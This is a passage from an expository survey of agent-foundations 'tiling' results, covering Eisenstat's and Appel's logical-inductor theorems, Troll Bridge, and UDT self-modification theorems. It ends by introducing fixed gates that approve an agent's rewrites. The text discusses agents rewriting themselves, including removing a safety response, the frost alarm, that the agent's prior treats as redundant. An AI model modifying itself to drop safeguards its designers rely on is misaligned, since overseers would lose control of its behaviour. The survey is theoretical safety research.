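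This creates a difficulty for any theorem about the limit. From hour 20 onwards, all the remaining hours together count for 1/2^19, or about two millionths. Even the worst plan for those hours is within two millionths of the best, so it would mean very little to prove that the agent's plan is as good as any other "in the limit". Eisenstat's theorem therefore uses a rescaled utility. Let δ(t) be at least as large as the most that the actions from turn t onwards can change U. The rescaled value of a plan is

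1/2 + (U(plan) − U(the same plan, but with the agent's actual choice on turn t)) / 2δ(t).

A plan that includes the agent's actual choice on turn t has a rescaled value of 1/2. With δ(20) = 1/2^19, a plan that wastes hour 20 loses 1/2^20 of utility, which lowers its rescaled value to 1/4. Rescaling makes the loss as easy to detect at hour 20 as at hour 2.

On each turn, the agent uses the inductor's prices to estimate the rescaled value of taking action 0 now and then following its own later choices. It does the same for action 1, and takes the action with the higher estimate, or 0 if the estimates are equal.

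### Trust one turn at a time

The theorem compares the agent with an efficiently computable program B that outputs an action for each turn. For example, B might switch the boiler on every third hour. For any constant number of turns c that meets the assumption below, the agent comes to expect its own choices to be at least as good as following B for c turns and then returning to its own choices. It may rate its own choices slightly lower on a given turn, but the shortfall shrinks to zero.

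The agent can describe its next action as "whatever I choose" or name the action it will in fact choose, such as "boiler on". Eisenstat assumes that the expected utilities of these two descriptions converge, both after the agent's real past and after every altered past in which some or all of the last c actions were different. In each of these 2^c cases, the difference between the expected utilities must shrink at least as fast as some efficiently computable bound.

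The proof starts with a single turn:

1. By the assumption, "whatever I choose now" is worth about as much as the particular action that the agent will choose.
2. That action is worth at least as much as B's action, because the agent takes the one with the higher estimate.
3. The agent's own choice is therefore at least as good as following B for one turn, apart from a shrinking error.

It then moves to a second turn:

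4. The agent's present estimate for "B's action now, then my own choices" is about equal to what it expects that estimate to be one hour from now. This is the result about expected later values from the previous section.
5. An hour from now, "whatever I choose" will again be worth about as much as the particular action chosen. **This step needs the assumption for an altered past**, since it supposes that B took the last action.
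6. That action will again be worth at least as much as B's.
7. Following B for one turn is therefore at least as good as following it for two, and by line 3 the agent's own choices are at least as good as either.

The same argument extends the comparison to a third turn, and so on up to c. Appel had not rigorously checked one step, which concerns how quickly two of the later estimates converge.

### Programs that the agent can work out in advance

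In line 6, the agent replaces "B's next action" with a particular action, so it must be able to calculate what B will do. It can do this if B is a timetable, but not if B is a program that turns the boiler off whenever the inductor's price for frost falls below 1 cent, because the agent doesn't know its own future prices. It may also be unable to do this for a program that responds to the weather, since that could require simulating the weather.

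A successor worth building would usually respond to its surroundings and might well be another logical inductor, but the theorem covers neither case. By the Vingean principle, a parent should trust a successor whose actions it can't predict, but this agent compares itself only with programs whose actions it can predict. Appel therefore thinks the proof avoids most of the hard part of tiling. In line 5, the agent also has to treat its own later choices as particular actions, and Appel doubts a general proof could work that way.

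The comparison also covers only a temporary handover, whereas a self-modification usually has no set end. B takes over for c turns, and then the original agent resumes control.

### Actions the agent never takes

To evaluate B, the agent has to estimate the results of actions that it would not normally take. One way is to condition on them, as in *evidential decision theory*, which evaluates an action by what the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. Suppose the agent gives each of B's next three actions an independent probability of 1 percent, so that all three together have a probability of one in a million. Conditioning on them means dividing by that probability, which magnifies errors, as with the self-trust theorem. An error of one in ten million becomes an error of 0.1. *Musings on Exploration* describes the same effect for conditional estimates in general.

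Eisenstat's setting avoids the division by putting the actions directly into the formula for U. The agent can even calculate what an action it rejected earlier would have achieved. But a formula whose only input is the agent's actions has trouble representing an environment that responds to predictions of those actions. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would not take a second box, which contains $1,000. With the contents held fixed, taking both boxes always gives $1,000 more, so the agent learns to take both and finds the closed box empty. *Causal decision theory*, which evaluates actions by their effects alone, also recommends taking both. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) notes that Eisenstat's result requires an assumption that excludes such cases.

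Without a formula for U, the agent may never find out that it is wrong about an action it avoids. For example, *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* reports that the logical induction criterion doesn't guarantee that an agent choosing between $5 and $10 learns to take the $10. If the agent believes that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing, it takes the $5, and no later observation contradicts the belief. Appel later disputed one proof that different logical inductors can settle on different choices, but still suspected that the order in which proofs appear could lead an inductor to either choice.

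The agent also gets no feedback on a rewrite it has never installed. An agent can force itself to try every action occasionally, which is called *exploration*. But *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* points out that such an agent would eventually press a button that destroys the world. Installing an unsafe successor could be just as irreversible.

### Missing records

A logical inductor assigns prices to all sentences without singling out the relevant ones. If an agent chooses between two actions each turn, it has more than a trillion possible histories after 40 turns. The inductor's traders may be unable to compute which history is the real one, in which case they couldn't pick out the sentences about utility to bet on. In Eisenstat's theorem, the traders are therefore given a record of the agent's past actions.

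Suppose the heating program instead logs only the last 24 hours, and assumes that before then it did what an agent like itself would have done. It is considering whether to follow a timetable for 48 hours. At hour 30, the first six hours of the timetable will have dropped out of the log, and the program will assume that it made those choices itself. Its estimate at that point will be about a different past, so the program can't rely on that estimate now. In the theorem, the comparison can't be longer than the log, however large c is.

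A self-modifying agent also has to be careful about what "an agent like me" refers to. If it refers to the original code, then after a rewrite the agent will be estimating the results of actions that no agent takes. Appel avoids this by defining the nth action as the one chosen by the nth agent in the chain of successors, whatever its code.

### An environment that punishes the expected choice

Suppose the environment contains a simulation of the agent. On each turn, the environment gives a reward of 0 for the action the simulation selects and 1 for the other action. The agent always does what its simulation does, so the option "whatever I choose" is worth 0.

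For a particular action, the agent uses the formula for U. If the simulation selects 1, then action 0 pays 1. If the simulation selects 0, then action 0 pays 0. An agent that favoured one action would learn that the other one pays better, so it ends up giving each a probability of about 1/2. The expected value of action 0 is therefore

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2,

and the same goes for action 1. The starting assumption requires "whatever I choose" and the chosen action to have the same value, but here the values are 0 and 1/2.

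The agent also has a good reason to rewrite itself. If the environment keeps simulating the old code, a successor that always takes the opposite action receives 1 every time. A tiling theorem is meant to show that the agent has no motive to change, so it has to exclude this environment by some fairness assumption.

### Longer and longer horizons

Letting c grow with time, so that on turn t the agent trusts itself for the next t turns, may not work, because the number of altered pasts would grow too. Even if we need only pasts that an efficient program could produce, we keep adding new cases, each with its own rate of convergence. If the case added on turn t takes 2^t turns to become accurate, there may never be a turn on which all the cases are accurate enough.

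The errors also add up along the chain. If the agent underestimates its own choices by 0.001 at each step, the errors add up to at most 0.01 over ten steps, but over a thousand steps they could cover the whole range from 0 to 1. Appel compares the agent to a swimmer who knows that anybody who keeps swimming can reach a distant island. The swimmer may still stay on land if they doubt, at every stroke, that they will choose to make the next one. The heating program could similarly reject a year-long maintenance plan because it isn't confident that it will still follow the plan in October.

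### Copying the successor's next move

Appel's later *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* looks only one turn ahead. On each turn, the agent now selects both an action and the program that will choose next. The argument has four assumptions:

- "Whatever I choose" has the same expected utility as the action and program actually chosen.
- The environment is fair, so the value of an action and a successor doesn't depend on which program selected them.
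- The agent will be able to calculate what any program under consideration would do next, and to do the same.
- The agent's present estimate, given some fact about its next choice, equals what it expects its next estimate to be given that fact.

Suppose the agent thinks that handing over to B is strictly better than keeping its present design. Next turn, B would take some action and choose a successor. If the agent keeps its design, it can then calculate B's choices and copy them. It will choose differently only if it finds something at least as good by its later estimate, and by the fourth assumption it trusts that estimate now. Keeping its design is therefore at least as good as handing over to B, which contradicts the supposition. If the assumptions hold on every turn and the agent breaks ties in favour of its present design, it will always choose a successor that maximises expected utility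 in the same way.

The third assumption matters even in a fair environment. Suppose the boiler restarts only if someone opens six valves in the right order, and the heating program has only part of the order stored, while B has all of it. The program has a reason to hand over to B. But if it can read the next valve from B's code, it can open that valve itself and keep its own design.

The result covers more successors than Eisenstat's theorem. B may respond to the environment, and the present agent needn't know what B will do, as long as its later self can calculate B's move. The result therefore doesn't cover a successor that is too clever for the later self to simulate.

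Appel uses conditioning here, which changes the values in the punishing environment. Given that the agent takes action 0, the simulation also selected 0, so the payoff is 0. The first assumption now holds, since every description of the choice has value 0, but the second fails because the same action would have a higher payoff if a different program selected it.

The argument in *Probabilistic Tiling* is unfinished. It requires exact equalities, but a logical inductor satisfies some of the conditions only in the limit. A commenter objected to the fourth assumption because an inductor never becomes certain of some true sentences. Appel replied that the agent needs the assumption only for facts it will have settled by the next turn, but later expressed less confidence in it.

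The proof also rules out exploring with occasional random actions, because it requires the later agent always to take the action it rates highest. But without exploration, the agent may have no reliable conditional estimates for actions that it almost never takes.

### Spurious proofs

A proof-based agent can also go wrong when it reasons about its own choice. Let φ be the statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing", and suppose the agent takes $5 if it finds a proof of φ in T, and takes the $10 otherwise.

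1. Suppose φ is provable in T.
2. The agent then finds a proof and takes the $5.
3. It doesn't take the $10, so φ is trivially true.

T can carry out this argument, so it proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, T proves φ, and the agent takes the $5. The proof of φ is *spurious*. It is valid, but φ is true only because the agent rejects the $10, and it rejects the $10 only because it has proved φ.

A common remedy is the *chicken rule*, which makes the agent immediately take any action it proves it will not take. A consistent T then can't prove which action the agent will reject, so line 3 no longer makes φ trivially true. Eisenstat's *Troll Bridge* problem shows that the chicken rule allows another failure of the same kind.

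### A troll that punishes bad logic

An agent can cross a bridge for a utility of 10 or stay where it is for 0. If the agent crosses and T is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. *Troll Bridge* presents the problem in this form. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a version without the story, with payoffs of 10, 5 and 0.

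The agent takes the action for which it can prove the highest utility, and stays if it can prove nothing useful. Now let φ be the statement "if the agent crosses, the utility is −10".

1. Suppose φ is provable in T and the agent crosses.
2. By its code, the agent crosses only if T also proves that crossing gives a utility higher than −10.
3. Its run is a finite calculation, so T proves that it crosses. T therefore proves two different values for the utility, and is inconsistent.
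4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
5. So if φ is provable, φ is true.

Löb's theorem now gives a proof of φ. T also proves that staying gives 0, so the agent stays.

Staying is a reasonable choice for an agent that insists on proof, since it can't prove that T is consistent. A commenter gave a simple defence of the argument: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is safe, so I have proved my own consistency, and therefore I am inconsistent. But the agent's certainty about the explosion seems wrong, because an agent that isn't sure whether T is consistent should presumably be unsure whether the bridge would blow up.

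The mistake is clearer when the agent uses probabilities. Suppose its probability function P assigns 0 to everything T refutes. The agent follows the chicken rule, so if P(cross) = 0 it crosses, and if P(stay) = 0 it stays. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility conditional on taking it, and stays if the expected utilities are equal. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent's reason for crossing is that P(cross) = 0.

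Suppose again that φ is provable and that the agent crosses. If P(cross) were above 0, crossing would have an expected utility of −10 and the agent would have stayed. So P(cross) = 0, which means the chicken rule made the agent cross, and the troll blows up the bridge. Again, φ is true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem T proves φ, and the agent never crosses.

An agent that gave the explosion a probability of 1 percent would expect to gain 10 × 0.99 − 10 × 0.01 = 9.8 by crossing. The agent that reasons about proofs refuses however small it considers the risk, and it would still refuse if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001. Learning agents that don't reason about proofs can also fail to cross if the troll punishes exploration. But they cross if they start out optimistic, whereas the argument from Löb's theorem makes an agent refuse whatever its starting beliefs, as long as they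 respect logic.

### The same argument against a successor

A parent deciding whether to build a successor can face nearly the same problem as the agent in Troll Bridge. In the register example, suppose the successor is certain to act and writes the wrong numbers if and only if T is inconsistent. A parent that is 99 percent sure T is consistent expects to gain $9.80 by building it.

That calculation didn't condition on the parent's own decision. Suppose instead that the parent uses the chicken rule and conditional expectations, with "build" in place of "cross", and that P assigns probability 0 to exactly the sentences T refutes. Suppose also that T proves "if the parent builds, it loses $1,000", and the parent builds anyway. It would do so only if P(build) = 0, so T must refute "the parent builds". But from that refutation and the parent's code, T can also prove that the parent builds, so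 T is inconsistent and the successor writes the wrong numbers. The claim is therefore true if T proves it, and by Löb's theorem T does prove it.

The parent can still be 99 percent sure that T is consistent. But it assigns at most 1 percent probability to building the successor, all of it to cases where T is inconsistent. So if the parent evaluates its decision this way, replacing proofs with probabilities isn't enough for it to trust a successor.

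### Do logical inductors cross the bridge?

A logical inductor doesn't give theorems probability 1 as soon as T proves them, so the argument doesn't transfer directly. In the version for inductors, the agent gets 0.5 for staying and 1 for crossing, but if it crosses because it is exploring, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. *Troll Bridge* reports, without giving the derivation, that such an agent might cross successfully for a long time, then find the proof from Löb's theorem and stop crossing.

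Appel examined the claim in *Passing Troll Bridge*, and whether it holds seems to depend on details of the algorithm. If prices jump to $1 as soon as a proof appears, the agent probably does stop crossing. The standard algorithm appears to allow the same failure. It limits each trader's losses in every plausible world, but once a sentence has a proof, its shares are worth $1 in all of those worlds. A trader can then buy an enormous number of them without risking a loss, and outweigh all the other traders. If the sentence is about what crossing leads to, these purchases can change the agent's choice, so a proof of an outcome helps to bring the outcome about, which provides the link from "provable" to "true" that an argument from Löb's theorem needs.

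Appel's modified algorithm also limits the number of shares that a trader can buy or sell at once. It adds a trader, the enforcer, that buys shares in "crossing succeeds" whenever their price falls below 51 cents and spends its whole budget by the time the price reaches 50.5 cents. Until that budget runs out, crossing looks better than staying, which is worth 50 cents. The other traders can push the price down only by selling shares that usually pay $1, so on average they lose money to the enforcer.

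The proof relies on a claim that Appel considered extremely likely but didn't prove, that traders who make losing bets against a much richer opponent will, with high probability, never catch up. It also assumes that news of successful crossings arrives at least as fast as news of explosions. The modified algorithm isn't strictly a logical inductor, because some efficient traders can exploit it with rapidly growing bets on sentences that already have proofs. Appel reports that all the theorems about logical inductors still hold for it, but calls the solution a hack and expects a proper solution not to need exploration.

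*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* objects to any solution that relies on a loose connection between beliefs and proofs, because tightening the connection should improve the agent's beliefs but would make its decisions worse in this case. The post suggests separating the agent's conditional expectation from its estimate of what would happen if it crossed. The Löb argument begins by supposing that T proves crossing is bad. If the estimate could stay high under that supposition, the agent would cross for a good reason, the troll would leave the bridge alone, and the proof would fail. With no such proof, the conditional expectation could also stay high. The two numbers would then agree in practice, as they should, because a bookmaker can exploit an agent whose numbers differ. The post doesn't construct an agent that works this way.

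## When does an updateless agent have no reason to modify itself?

An agent can have a reason to modify itself even if its beliefs are accurate and it trusts its later beliefs completely. In *counterfactual mugging*, a thought experiment by Vladimir Nesov, a reliable predictor flips a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads.

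Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth 1/2 × $100 − 1/2 × $10 = $45 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But once the coin lands heads, the agent can no longer get the $100, so if it decides by its updated beliefs, it keeps its $10. The agent can foresee this before the flip, so it has a reason to rewrite itself into an agent that pays.

*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this motive. A UDT agent chooses the response that looks best according to its *prior*, the probabilities it had before it observed anything. After heads it still values paying at $45, so it pays without modifying itself. Demski and colleagues knew of no published proof that UDT tiles, so they set out to supply one in *Understanding Trust*, though they call their theorems sketches.

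### Two versions of the theory

A *policy* assigns a response to each observation the agent might make. Memories count as part of an observation. Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time. After observation o, it takes the action a with the highest value of

E(u | my response to o is a),

where u is utility and E is the expected value according to the prior. In 2010 Dai published UDT 1.1, which compares whole policies, picks the one with the highest expected utility, and follows it.

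A game with two buttons shows why he changed the theory. The agent presses red or green, forgets which one it pressed, and then chooses again. It knows the payouts and which try it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 compares the four possible policies, which are worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and presses green twice.

UDT 1.0 has to guess what it does on the other try. Suppose its prior gives probability q to the other press being green, regardless of which button it presses now. It then expects 10q dollars from green and 5(1 − q) dollars from red, so it prefers red when q is below 1/3. With q = 0.2, for example, it expects $2 from green and $4 from red, so it presses red on both tries and gets $5. If it didn't know which try it was on, both presses would be responses to the same observation, and it would choose green.

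The agent with q = 0.2 has a reason to modify itself. Suppose it has a third option on the first try, to press green and rewire itself to press green on the second try too. This option is worth $10, compared with the $4 it expects from red.

### Choosing a whole policy at once

Demski and colleagues treat self-modifying actions as a special class, each of which fixes the agent's responses to particular observations. Each also has a double that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent, such as a robot only pretending to solder its own circuits. We find the *effective policy* of a self-modifying agent by replacing each self-modifying action with its double, writing in the responses that the action would have fixed, and repeating until no self-modification is left. For example, if rewiring makes the agent press green next, "press green and rewire, then press red" has the effective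 policy "press green, then press green". The definition requires that modifications never conflict or form a loop.

The first theorem assumes only *Policy Fairness*, which holds if any two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility.

**Theorem 1.** Under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy.

The proof takes one line. Any self-modifying policy has an effective policy, which contains no self-modification and by assumption is worth just as much.

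Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in one calculation, so no part of it has to trust another. The calculation is also unrealistic, since with 20 observations and two possible responses to each, UDT 1.1 has to compare 1,048,576 policies. A capable agent would have to do some of its thinking when it meets a new situation, and under the Vingean principle its earlier self should be able to trust the result without working it out in advance.

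UDT 1.0 fits that picture better because it chooses each response only when the agent needs it. The second theorem about it has to exclude cases like the button game with q = 0.2, and does so by assuming *Policy Coordination*. This assumption says that if a policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent actually follows, then each of its responses, judged on its own, must look at least as good as the agent's actual response. The game violates this assumption because pressing green twice is better overall than pressing red twice, but with q = 0.2 a single green press looks worse than a single red one.

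**Theorem 2.** Under Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action.

To prove it, suppose the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Policy Fairness implies that its effective policy is as good as its actual policy. Policy Coordination then implies that the response in the effective policy looks at least as good as the self-modifying action, which contradicts the supposition.

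This proof also explains little about how an agent could come to trust itself. Demski and colleagues call Policy Coordination bold and unjustifiable because it amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

### Trust from knowing the rule

The third theorem replaces that belief with reasoning about the rule the agent follows. It has five assumptions:

- *Limited Self-Modification*: a self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the new response isn't self-modifying.
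- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: a self-modifying action is worth the same as its double, given that the agent responds to the other observation in the way the modification would have fixed.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: consider the best pair of responses to two observations. If the agent supposes only that its second response will be the one from this pair, without supposing which response that is, it must still expect at least the pair's full value from a suitable first response. ("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that gives the highest value.)
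- *Action Coordination*: the agent is certain that the second response that looks best on its own is also the one from the best pair.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, so that each response it gives will be the one that looks best on its own. It needn't know which response that is.

**Theorem 3.** Under these five assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action.

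We can follow the proof in the button game. The agent is on its first try and is considering whether to press green and rewire itself. An "ordinary" press is one without rewiring.

1. Pressing green and rewiring is worth the same as an ordinary green press, given that the second press will be green. This is Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. That is worth at most as much as the best ordinary first press, given that the second press will be green.
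3. That is worth at most as much as the best pair of presses.
4. The best pair is worth at most as much as the best ordinary first press, given that the second press will be *whichever one belongs to the best pair*. **This step needs Faith in Joint Argmax.**
5. By Action Coordination, we can replace the condition in line 4 with "given that the second press will be *whichever one looks best on its own*".
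6. The agent is already certain of this new condition, by Knowledge of Decision Procedure, so we can drop it. What remains is the value of the best ordinary first press.

Rewiring is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary button press. The agent concludes this by reasoning about its decision rule, without having to work out which button it will press later.

Action Coordination excludes the agent with q = 0.2, because red looks best on its own but green belongs to the best pair. It allows an agent with q above 1/3. An earlier version of the theorem used a stronger assumption, that learning one response never changes which other response is best. No agent in the button game could meet that assumption, because the best press is always the same color as the other press.

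### A world that doesn't reward rewriting

All three theorems assume some form of fairness, meaning that outcomes depend on what an agent does and not on how it computes its choice. Demski and colleagues think every tiling theorem needs such an assumption, because an environment, like the one that keeps simulating the agent's old code, could penalize agents for keeping their design.

However, the proofs use only half of the assumption, that a self-modification is worth no more than the same behaviour without it. The theorems would still hold in a world that penalized every agent for rewriting itself, although that world would also be unfair.

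*Coherent Care*, a 2026 essay by Demski, defines decision problems with a kind of fairness, in that a problem may depend on what the agent's decision procedure would do in any situation, including imaginary ones, but not on its source code. Counterfactual mugging qualifies because the predictor needs to know only whether the agent would pay. However, the people who maintain a real system can read its code and may treat the system differently because of what they find.

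Policy Fairness also rules out problems where the computation a program uses affects how well it does. Suppose the heating program could switch to a routine that gives the same response to every thermometer reading but uses half the electricity. If the program's goal includes a low power bill, the new routine is worth more than the old one even though both respond identically, which violates Policy Fairness. The program then has a good reason to modify itself, and the theorems don't apply. Many of the rewrites people would want from a self-improving program are efficiency gains like this one.

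Another difficulty arises when an agent judges actions by what they are evidence of. The discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) raises the possibility that, under the prior, a later decision is correlated with facts that the earlier decision isn't. For example, the heating program's prior might link choosing full power tonight to leaky pipes, because other programs that make this choice tend to run in old buildings. Choosing full power tonight would then be evidence of leaky pipes. Fixing the same response through a rewrite at noon might not be, so the rewrite looks better than leaving the choice until tonight. Fine-Grained Fairness excludes this case by requiring the rewrite and the later choice to have equal value.

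A reply in that discussion points out that tiling arguments always depend on assumptions, so the useful question is under which assumptions a design tiles. A counterexample then shows which assumption we need, and we can ask how much we lose by making that assumption.

### Knowing the value of an unknown choice

Faith in Joint Argmax is the most demanding of the five assumptions. Suppose the agent knows the payouts of the button game but can't fully predict its own calculations, so it is only 90 percent sure that "whichever press belongs to the best pair" means green. If it presses green now, it expects 0.9 × $10 = $9. The best pair is worth $10, so the assumption fails. The agent then prefers to rewire itself, which guarantees the $10, even though it would very likely make the right choice later without rewiring.

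Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next move in chess will be before you know what it is. They admit that the assumption comes close to violating the Vingean principle.

To use the decision rule, the agent must also not know what it will choose. If it could work out that it would press green, it would assign probability zero to "I press red", and an expected value conditional on a probability-zero event is undefined. The theorem thus describes an agent that knows exactly how much its response will be worth without knowing which response it will give.

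The proof also requires the agent to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, because it has expectations about what its own expectations will favour. Demski and colleagues suggest using the uncomputable, self-describing probability function by Christiano and others. But an agent that knows its own values only to within a margin might not be able to tell which of two nearly equal responses its rule will select, and Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure both require certainty.

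### Small rewrites and ties

Limited Self-Modification excludes most real rewrites. The heating program can fix its response to a reading of exactly 2°C, but it can't replace its scheduling routine, because that would change its response to every reading. A modification also can't inspect the current policy and decide what to change, and it must always work as intended.

Demski and colleagues expect that later theorems can relax the limit considerably, but not remove it for agents that learn from experience. A permanent rewrite affects infinitely many future responses. At any point, the agent has seen only some of the consequences, so it can never finish learning whether the rewrite was good.

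In Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation, as the *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) explains. The earlier work treated self-modification as a special class of actions whose effects were certain. The new model is closer to a physical machine, which might damage its own memory while doing something else. Demski calls the improvement incremental.

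Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorems rule out only a *strict* preference for self-modification. If the agent in the button game is certain that it will press green on the second try, then pressing green now is worth $10 with or without the rewiring, so UDT 1.0 permits both options. Breaking ties in favour of the present design would prevent the rewiring, as would a small penalty for every rewrite.

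Ties matter for safety because an agent may be indifferent to something its designers care about. Suppose the heating program's prior treats the frost alarm as redundant. The program then expects to lose nothing if it stops sounding the alarm at a certain temperature, so the theorems don't rule out a modification that removes that response. This is true even if the designers know the alarm is needed, because loss in the theorems is defined by the agent's prior.

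### A prior worth deferring to

UDT needs to know the prior, which is a difficulty even when the agent has unlimited computing power. *Coherent Care* describes this requirement as a real disadvantage compared with causal and evidential decision theory, which can work from the agent's present beliefs. The problem is much larger for an agent that is uncertain about mathematics.

Demski and colleagues want to base a more realistic theorem on logical induction. But an inductor's early prices can be almost anything, so if UDT used the prices from day 1 as its prior, arbitrary numbers would determine everything the agent did later. If UDT used today's prices, it would lose the advantage of being updateless.

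A version of counterfactual mugging illustrates the desired behavior. The predictor's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at first, and the agent sees some practice flips before the one that counts. If all 20 practice flips land heads, the probability of heads on the next flip is 21/22.

In one version of the game, the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing these 20 heads. Paying has an expected value of 1/22 × $100 − 21/22 × $10 = −$5, so UDT 1.1 refuses. It would pay only if the probability of heads were below 10/11. In the other version, the predictor considers every sequence of practice flips that the agent might have seen, and the chance of receiving the $100 after tails equals the total probability that the agent would pay. Here, agreeing to pay after 20 heads also raises the agent's expected winnings after all the other sequences, so UDT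 1.1 pays.

UDT therefore acts on new evidence unless its response to that evidence affects what happens in cases where the evidence is different. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own calculations in the same way. If the heating program calculates that a scheduling routine is faulty, it should normally act on that result, even if its early prices assigned a very high probability to the routine working. Demski and colleagues don't yet know which conditions on a logical inductor would produce this behaviour.

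*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* explains why uncertainty about calculations is harder to handle than uncertainty about observations. An agent that is uncertain only about observations can choose a complete policy at the start, and its later selves can follow it without thinking. But later selves that have done more mathematics are smarter than the agent that chose the policy. The original agent can't write down a response to every result they might find, so it has to choose a complicated program for them to run. It must then again judge a successor whose actions it can't predict.

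One compromise is to run a logical inductor for a short time and let it choose a policy for using the conclusions of an inductor that runs longer. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* shows that this works in several cases that seemed to require an agent to be updateless about logic. According to the post, however, it probably won't give the insight that a real solution would. Another compromise, *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, lets the agent change some of the probabilities it uses for decisions without fully updating on its evidence.

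### Turning beliefs into observations

UDT also needs a list of possible observations, since a policy assigns a response to each of them. A list of thermometer readings isn't enough for a logical inductor, because its prices can change through computation alone, without a new reading. Demski and colleagues propose treating the inductor's entire list of prices as its observation.

A logical inductor can't assign probabilities to observations of its own prices. On any given day it prices only finitely many sentences, and a sentence that states all those prices is longer than any sentence it prices. Updateless decision theory (UDT) would therefore have to average over possible price lists without any probabilities to weight them by.

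*Bayesian Logical Induction*, an unpublished idea of Sam Eisenstat's that Demski and colleagues describe in an appendix, gives these long sentences prices of their own. It starts from a logical inductor whose prices obey the basic laws of probability every day. For example, the prices of a sentence and its negation must always add up to $1. It rounds the prices so that only finitely many lists are possible on each day, and then adds these conditions:

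- Given that a certain list will be the price list on a later day, the present probability of each sentence is its price on that list.
- Given the lists for several later days, the latest one counts.
- The present price of a sentence equals the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by the probability of each list.

Suppose a sentence costs 30 cents today, and only two lists are possible tomorrow, one that prices it at 90 cents and one that prices it at 10. The lists must then have probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, since 1/4 × 90 + 3/4 × 10 = 30. Tomorrow, the inductor learns which list is correct and changes the sentence's price by an ordinary Bayesian update on that fact. Traders can't exploit the added prices if the sentences being priced are too long for any trader to buy or sell that day.

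An inductor that is certain tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's also satisfies the conditions, but this solution is useless. Its averages are correct, but it gives any change in price probability zero, so it can't update on a change that occurs. Demski and colleagues regard the construction as incomplete for this reason. They also propose a version without rounding, which averages over small neighbourhoods of price lists, but their formula appears to lack a factor. As the neighbourhoods shrink, their probabilities shrink too, so the average goes to zero instead of the present price.

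UDT 1.0 must also estimate the consequences of responses such as "if my price list is Q, I switch the boiler off", where Q is a very long list. Demski and colleagues suggest two further conditions to extend the inductor's knowledge of short sentences to long ones. The first is that the expected values of two quantities should add up to the expected value of their sum. The second, which comes from Martín Soto, is that if the inductor believes something is true of every number, it should believe it of each particular number, even one too long for it to have considered.

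Demski and colleagues conjecture that some version of all these conditions would let them adapt UDT 1.0 to logical induction and prove a more realistic tiling theorem. Nobody has done so yet. In an earlier attempt, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making* (2023), Soto and Demski found conditions for defining a form of UDT for logical inductors. Demski and colleagues say that this form wasn't very good, and the attempt didn't produce a tiling theorem.

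### Tiling with errors

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims to go further and prove a version of Theorem 3 for agents that make errors. It is an undated note on the personal website of Ed, a mathematics PhD student who gives no surname, and it shows no sign of outside review.

The note begins by allowing the agent to undervalue its later choice by up to ε, so line 4 of the proof has an error of at most ε. The later lines are exact equalities and leave the error unchanged, so a self-modification is worth at most ε more than the best ordinary action. This part of the argument is correct. The agent that was 90 percent sure of its later press undervalued that choice by $1, and it valued rewiring at exactly $1 more than an ordinary press.

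Errors in Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure add up in the same way. Lines 5 and 6 each replace one condition on the second response with another. If utility lies between 0 and 1, each replacement changes the expected value by at most the probability that the new condition fails given the old one, plus the probability that the old condition fails given the new one.

The note then argues that all these errors shrink to zero, on average over time, for an agent that uses a logical inductor and faces the same decision repeatedly. The proof has a gap, because conditioning on a rare action magnifies errors. If the two conditions have a 0.1 percent probability of disagreeing, that probability could rise to 100 percent given an action that is only 0.1 percent likely. The lemma that makes the errors vanish therefore applies only to actions whose probability stays above zero, but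 the theorem depends on the largest error over *all* ordinary actions, including those the agent has stopped taking. In another proof, the note itself treats an action the agent doesn't take as having probability zero.

This version of the theorem also assumes that the same first response is best whatever the second response is. This assumption excludes the button game, where the best first press depends on the second.

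Ed proposes another approach that avoids both problems. The agent commits to trying every pair of ordinary responses infinitely often, but in a shrinking share of its decisions, so that it can measure what each pair is worth. It doesn't have to try any rewrites, because under Fine-Grained Fairness a rewrite is worth the same as some pair of ordinary responses. This approach requires payoffs that stay the same on average from round to round, and a world in which the agent can survive trying every pair.

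The conclusion is still only about averages. An agent could strongly prefer to rewrite itself in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and its average preference would still go to zero, since that sequence includes only seven of the first million rounds. But if the rewrite is permanent, the agent needs only one of those rounds to carry it out.

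## Can a fixed checker or statistical tests give the guarantee?

The tiling theorems concern agents that have no motive to change the wrong things about themselves. Designers might instead try to make the agent's motives irrelevant by putting one small, trusted program in charge of all changes, keeping that program fixed, and requiring the agent to submit evidence for every rewrite. We call any procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed modification a *gate*. A gate can require a formal proof or accept test results.

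### Can engineers ignore the obstacle?

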